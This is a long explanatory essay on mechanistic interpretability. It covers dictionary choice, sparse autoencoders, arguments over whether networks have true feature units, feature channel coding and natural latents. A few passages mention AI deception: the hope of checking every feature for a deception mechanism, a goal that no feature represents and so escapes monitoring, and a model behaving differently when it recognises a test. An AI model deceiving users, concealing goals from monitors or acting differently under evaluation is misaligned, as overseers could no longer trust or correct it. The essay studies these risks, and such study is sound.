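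Suppose half of the colours in the layer with 32 colours and 32 shapes are warm, and we fit a linear probe to each dictionary to detect warm colours. With labelled examples of all 1,024 objects, both probes can be perfect. With only 200 random examples, the factored dictionary is much better, because those examples will usually include every colour. The composed dictionary has a separate latent for each object, so its probe has no labelled examples for at least 824 of the latents.

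Suppose we want to detect the XOR of "warm" and "angular". A linear probe on the factored dictionary is at most 75% accurate, however many examples we collect, while a probe on the composed dictionary is correct for every object in its training data.

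## Arguments about the aim: a unique basis or a predictive theory

If different dictionaries are better for different jobs, it is unclear whether researchers should keep looking for a single correct one. Some think they should, because a network has real parts that a good enough method would find. Others think the search is based on a mistake, or that a good theory of networks would not need a preferred basis.

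### A list of true units

Olah considers finding the interpretable units arguably the central task because a network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking what it does on each one. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to check, but programmers can understand them by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, and Olah argues by analogy that people could read them if the activations divided into meaningful variables.

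Olah would like to define features without reference to people. He suggests that they might be the independent units that a representation decomposes into, or the things a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Either definition allows for features that no human understands.

The strongest practical reason for wanting a complete list is safety. Suppose developers want to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Switching off one latent for deception is not enough, because there may be others. With a list of all the model's features, they could check every one. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in their work on toy models, and it works only if the list is complete.

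Agreement between networks is the main theoretical reason to expect such a list. Peng and colleagues propose a "rigidity principle" that sparse descriptions of a sufficiently varied world tend to use the same concepts. They compare this to the Swadesh list in linguistics, a list of concepts that nearly all languages have a word for, such as "I", "river", "red" and "to drink". On their account, different models might represent the same atomic features along different directions, and larger models might represent more of them. People may be able to understand the features because human thought is also sparse.

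The atomic theory also offers an explanation for latents that seem to have several meanings. One latent in a small SAE for the Gemini embedding model responds to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Peng and colleagues could write its direction as a mixture of latents from their largest SAE, which separate these meanings. They also tested SAEs on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of detail, average recovery was best in one of the two largest SAE sizes.

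However, models may agree simply because most of them learn from similar text. The Swadesh list also doesn't show that languages share a complete vocabulary. Its standard versions have only about 100 to 200 entries, and languages divide up many other meanings differently. A common core of features would be an important discovery, but the safety argument also depends on the rare ones.

The atomic theory would be in doubt if the latents of today's largest SAEs kept splitting in even larger SAEs, despite enough latents being active at once. It would also be in doubt if common features failed to persist across SAE sizes in the residual streams of language models, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested it.

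### Variables without a common basis

Bushnaq believes that a network has definite variables, but not that they form a basis, as his example of animals and attributes illustrates. He tentatively guesses that circuits can mostly read features by projecting onto directions, but that the features don't add up to the activation vector and aren't always single numbers. If circuits read the same layer in different bases, that would explain why several dictionaries for one layer can each seem partly right. For example, the network could use "red" as a variable in one circuit and "red square" in another.

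It is hard to avoid finding too many variables. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations as input. If every such sum counts as a variable, a layer followed by 3,000 neurons has up to 3,000 variables, most of them as hard to understand as the neurons themselves. Bushnaq therefore needs a rule for grouping weights into circuits, but decompositions of the weights can be ambiguous too. One reader suggested using whichever mixture of units gives the shortest description of each input, so that an ordinary rabbit is "rabbit" and an unusually cute one is "rabbit" plus "cute". This rule permits several bases at once, but it also makes brevity the test of which variables are real.

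Counting connections in real language models would test Bushnaq's position. In his example, giving each circuit its own variables takes far fewer connections than using any single dictionary. If a single dictionary needed only slightly more connections than separate variables in real models, there would be little reason to give up on a common basis.

### Knowledge that no part represents

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questioned in 2024 whether a list of features could describe a network. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the claim that they represent everything this way, combined with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both are true, a long enough list of features completely describes the network's computation.

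Smith's main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose we explain how a chess player chooses a move by saying that the player has a picture of the board in mind. We then have to explain how the player chooses a move on the imagined board, which is almost the same problem. Adding a stored rule about how knights move doesn't help unless something can apply the rule. The chain of representations has to end in a mechanism that behaves correctly without consulting a further representation. Dennett calls the knowledge in such a mechanism *tacit*.

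AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may have tacit knowledge of this kind. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. The program stores its decision, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. Bacteria similarly behave in ways that promote their reproduction without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model could pursue a goal in this way, no list of its features would include the goal.

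Smith also argues that naming a feature still leaves its mechanism to be explained. Saying that a model has an "Arabic feature" explains little about how it recognises Arabic, because the feature might respond to letters of the alphabet or to grammar, which would be very different mechanisms. Some useful variables may not have a name in terms of the text. For example, a program that repeats a step needs a counter, but someone who looked only at inputs that produce high values of the counter would struggle to work out what it does.

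In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have said confidently that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He described a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, how does the feature understand it? He thinks this was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that give each feature a human meaning. He finds it more defensible to say that a network computes with atomic directions, whatever they mean, though he doubts this too. By his account, far fewer researchers now hold the strong view, and SAEs have proved more useful for exploration than for finding the true variables.

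The regress is a convincing argument against the idea that labels are enough, but most defenders of true units can accept it. Olah, for example, writes that the meaning of a variable ultimately comes from how operations use it. The chess argument is also compatible with atomic features. AlphaZero explicitly represents the positions it examines, even if nothing represents its overall reason for a move. Similarly, a network could compute entirely with atomic features and still have a goal that none of them represents. A complete list of its features would then exist, but it wouldn't provide the safety guarantee people wanted from it.

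One reader doubted that any experiment could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it clearly had a function but single directions described it badly. He cited research on multidimensional features, and conceded that a vaguer definition of "feature" could always include such cases. His own position would be weaker if researchers could reproduce a large model's behaviour from a list of features and their interactions, with the error approaching zero as the list grew.

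### Patterns and purposes

Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* suggests a more permissive view. A pattern is real, roughly, if it lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than a complete copy takes. One of his examples is a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, some of which have the wrong colour. If 1% of the dots are wrong, listing the errors takes about 73 bits, so describing the bars and then the errors takes far fewer bits than copying the picture. If half the dots are wrong, this method saves nothing, so by this definition there is no pattern.

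Two different patterns in the same data can both pass this test. Suppose one observer has a 20-bit rule that gets 10% of the dots wrong, and another has a 370-bit rule that gets 1% wrong. Correcting the errors takes about 422 bits for the first rule and 73 for the second, so each full description takes about 440 bits. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on whether the observer prefers simplicity or accuracy. A random basis would usually save no bits, so not every description is acceptable.

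In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation of a neural network depends on what its user already understands and wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They quote Vaintrob's slogan that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

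Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved in this direction for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works on problems that it considers critical for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for those problems and can be carried out with today's models. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or linear probes, and developing new ones only when these fail. It still welcomes curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

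In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), described research at Anthropic into how a Claude model behaved when it recognised that it was being tested. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. The summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a similarly modest aim, suggesting that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be valuable in combination with other safety techniques.

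This programme makes the choice of basis a practical matter. If a proxy task needs a dictionary, the best one is whichever does best on that task. The programme does not depend on Dennett's view, because someone could believe in true units and still think looking for them is a poor use of time.

One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks what Newton or Darwin could have predicted about the effects of their theories. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh thinks that judging research by whether it beats other methods will displace judging it by whether it produces understanding. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, and if they have to beat methods that don't look inside, only the research that does so will survive, even if it produced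 no understanding.

A different objection is that Dennett's observers see only the dots, while researchers can also inspect a network's weights and change its activations. Two descriptions that compress the activations equally well may therefore still differ in how well they match the mechanism. Purposes would matter much less if one dictionary turned out to be best for detecting concepts, editing behaviour and forecasting errors, but so far dictionaries have often ranked differently on different tasks.

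### Coordinates in physics

Physicists describe the same motion in many coordinate systems without asking which one nature uses. Take two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring. With suitable units, their small displacements *x*₁ and *x*₂ obey

*x*₁″ = −*x*₁ − *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *x*₂″ = −*x*₂ − *k*(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where two primes mean acceleration and *k* is the strength of the spring. If we use the sum *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the difference *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ instead, the equations become

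*s*″ = −*s* and *d*″ = −(1 + 2*k*)*d*.

Both pairs of equations predict the same motion, and quantities such as the total energy do not depend on which pair is chosen. Similarly, interpretability researchers could look for statements about a network that hold in every admissible basis, meaning every basis the architecture allows without a change in behaviour. Wentworth's work on coordinate-free interpretability takes this approach. Olah points out that in transformers without neuron layers, researchers can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, which avoids the problem of intermediate variables.

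The pendulums also show that coordinates can differ in more than convenience. The sum and the difference each evolve independently, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ affect each other. This makes the sum and the difference a special pair of axes, unless *k* is zero, when any pair works equally well. The example is closer to Bushnaq's view than to the view that all bases are equal, because the computation makes some variables special.

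The comparison with physics fails in two other ways. A ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from rotated axes, so a layer is more like a crystal, where some directions are physically different from others, than like empty space. We may also learn nothing about other networks from basis-independent facts about one network, whereas a law of motion applies to every pendulum.

A description that does not depend on a basis can also be long. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The matrices that write tokens into the stream and read them out together have 76.8 million entries. Their product, which shows how strongly each token directly promotes every other token, does not depend on the basis of the stream, but it has 2.5 billion entries. Physics succeeded because its laws are short as well as independent of coordinates. If basis-independent descriptions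 of language models could never be much shorter than the weights, they would offer little understanding.

A reader of Smith's essay compared features instead to the "holes" in a semiconductor, missing electrons that physicists treat as particles to make calculations easier. Smith doubted that physics was the best guide, because a feature is supposed to represent something, such as a language or a colour, and physicists don't have to explain what a hole represents.

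### Codes shared between neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, offer something closer to a general theory of how networks compute. They call it *feature channel coding*, and so far it mainly covers small networks that compute logical formulas. Each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons that compute it together. To detect whether inputs 3 and 6 are both 1, for instance, a network could send both inputs with weight 1 to the same two neurons. With a bias of −1, each neuron computes

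ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₆ − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Other features use other sets of neurons. The sets can overlap, as long as no two share so many neurons that the next layer confuses them.

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 on-off inputs and 16 hidden neurons to see whether training produces such codes. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the correct answer was "true" if both inputs in any pair were on. In one trained network, the code for inputs 3 and 11 had six neurons, the code for inputs 9 and 13 had four, and the two codes shared two neurons. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, had only two code neurons in common. When both were on, these neurons gave a weak false signal, and a neuron with a negative output weight helped to cancel it.

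Adler and colleagues also recovered the formula from the weights alone. They ignored the signs of the first layer's weights and matched each input to the other input with the most similar weights. This procedure found nearly all the pairs when a network had enough training data to learn its formula well.

The theory also gives an estimate of how much a network can compute. In another experiment, the networks had 32 inputs and *j* hidden neurons, and the answer was "true" if all four inputs in any of *k* groups were on. About half of the neurons pushed the output towards "true", and about half of their incoming weights were positive. This gives

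(*j*/2) × 16 = 8*j*

positive weights. A neuron in a group's code needs four of them, one for each input in the group, so there is room for about 2*j*/*k* code neurons per group. Errors began to accumulate when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2. The formula gives 2 when *k* equals *j*, and in networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, errors did begin at about as many groups as neurons. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had another method to fall back on.

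This is an impressive fit, but Shi and colleagues found the threshold in the same experiments, so it is not yet a forecast. The numbers also depend on the training data. For example, when 90% of the examples were true, very few neurons pushed towards "false". They list the work as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides some related evidence from a toy network that computes 100 features with about half as many neurons. Each feature uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The researchers took the activation strengths that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features that use the same number of neurons, the strongest output was the second feature, so the set of active neurons, rather than their exact strengths, identifies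 the feature.

Feature channel coding still requires a choice of basis, because it depends on which weights are positive, and rotating the neuron axes changes that. ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive amounts, which preserve the signs of the weights, so the theory holds in every admissible basis of a ReLU layer. The residual stream, however, allows rotations. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose writing each layer's weights as a product of two matrices, one that decodes the previous layer into separate features and one that maps those features to their new codes. Finding the first matrix is the familiar problem of choosing a dictionary, and their results on it are preliminary.

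Their first experiment is also relevant to Olah's suggestion that features are what a network would dedicate neurons to if it had enough. With eight pairs and 16 neurons, the network could have given each pair its own neuron, but it used overlapping codes instead. Olah's definition therefore doesn't describe what training produced here, though it may still describe an ideal network. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than solutions with dedicated neurons.

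A network that computed such formulas accurately well beyond the estimated limit would count against the theory. Finding no more shared codes in the neuron layers of trained language models than in random weights would also count against it.

### Prediction without explanation

If the aim is to predict a network's behaviour, a copy of the network does so perfectly, and a second network trained to imitate it might do nearly as well. Neither would help anyone understand the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to an oracle's prophecies, which people can believe only because of the oracle's track record.

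They therefore distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. For example, two programs can add the numbers from 1 to 4 in different ways. One keeps a running total of 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the other multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result. Both output 10. If we add 1 to the running total after the second step, the first program outputs 11. If we add 1 to the product before it is halved, the second outputs 10.5. An account must therefore predict the effects of interventions, as well as the outputs, to distinguish the programs.

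Requiring predictions about interventions therefore excludes many shallow forecasters, though perhaps not all, since an imitator could learn the effects of interventions from enough examples. A theory also has to be much shorter than the network and usable by people, so researchers still have to choose variables to state it in. Even the successful forecasts on unfamiliar inputs described earlier relied on attention heads or on variables that researchers had located. Aiming for prediction gives researchers a reason to choose particular variables, and it allows several choices if they forecast equally well.

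Explanatory faithfulness has a similar difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that the explanation's intermediate activations closely match the model's. A copy of a transformer with a rotated residual stream performs the same computation but has different activations. To count the copy as a match, we have to specify which changes of basis are allowed.

The case for a predictive theory of a network's internals would be weak if black-box forecasters consistently made better predictions, even on unfamiliar inputs and after interventions. Researchers would still have a reason to want explanations, but it would not be predictive accuracy.

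### A unique answer that nobody can read

A theorem could single out one dictionary whose elements no one can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could not understand, even with effort and good explanations. They call the hope that such concepts are absent or rare the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that interpretability cannot succeed without some version of this principle, but state that they do not argue that it is true.

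Peng and colleagues suggest that sparsity pushes people and machines towards the same concepts, which is a reason to hope that people could understand a uniquely identified dictionary. But their uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee this. If it identified a dictionary of concepts that people don't understand, a computer could still use it to monitor the model, but a person might learn more from a readable approximation.

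A unique answer also depends on assumptions. When the four coloured shapes form a flat square, independent component analysis returns colour and shape, while a dictionary limited to one element per object returns the four objects. Each answer is unique under its own assumptions, so we can't use uniqueness to choose the assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about SAEs, whose users have already assumed that features are sparse and linear.

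### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define variables that are unique, useful for prediction and translatable between different minds. They begin with several parts of the world, such as two batches of flips of the same biased coin. A *natural latent* is a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent of one another.
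- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone. (With more than two parts, a common version asks that we can still work it out after leaving out any one part.)

The coin's bias approximately meets both. Once we know the bias, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, and we can infer the bias from a large enough batch. Suppose the probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. If we guess which it is from 10 flips, we will be wrong about 27% of the time, but with 100 flips this falls to about 2%.

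Uniqueness has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Let the two parts be *X*₁ and *X*₂, so that redundancy gives Λ = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂). Let Λ′ be any other variable that satisfies mediation. Given Λ′, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂) are too. Independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so Λ is constant given Λ′, which means that Λ′ determines Λ. If Λ′ is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and they differ only in how their values are labelled.

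This result suggests how people might understand a network's variables. Suppose a person and a network make the same predictions about some data, and the person thinks in terms of a natural latent. Any variables of the network that account for everything the parts of the data have in common must then determine that latent, whatever basis the network uses. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions of the result that allow small errors in the conditions.

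These conditions are hard to meet, however. Any page of a long document is enough to identify the document's language, but knowing the language does not make the pages independent, because they also share a topic and an author. A variable that includes everything the pages share may satisfy mediation, but not all of it might be inferred from a single page. Some data have no natural latent. For example, if two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.5, the only variable that can be worked out exactly from either one alone is a constant, which doesn't make them independent.

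A natural latent also doesn't determine a set of axes. Suppose two texts describe the same coloured shape and have nothing else in common. Their natural latent is the object, which we can record as colour and shape, as colour and product, or as a number from 1 to 4. These are all relabellings of one variable. To isolate colour, we would need two texts that share a colour but not a shape.

The answer therefore depends on how we divide the world into parts. If the parts are individual coordinates of a layer, rotating the layer changes them. If they are whole activation vectors at different positions in a text, any invertible change of basis at each position preserves both conditions for a natural latent, so the claim that a quantity is a natural latent is a good example of one that holds in every admissible basis. Natural latents would be of little use for interpretability, though, if researchers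 could find only obvious ones in real networks, such as the language of a text, and these explained little of the networks' behaviour.
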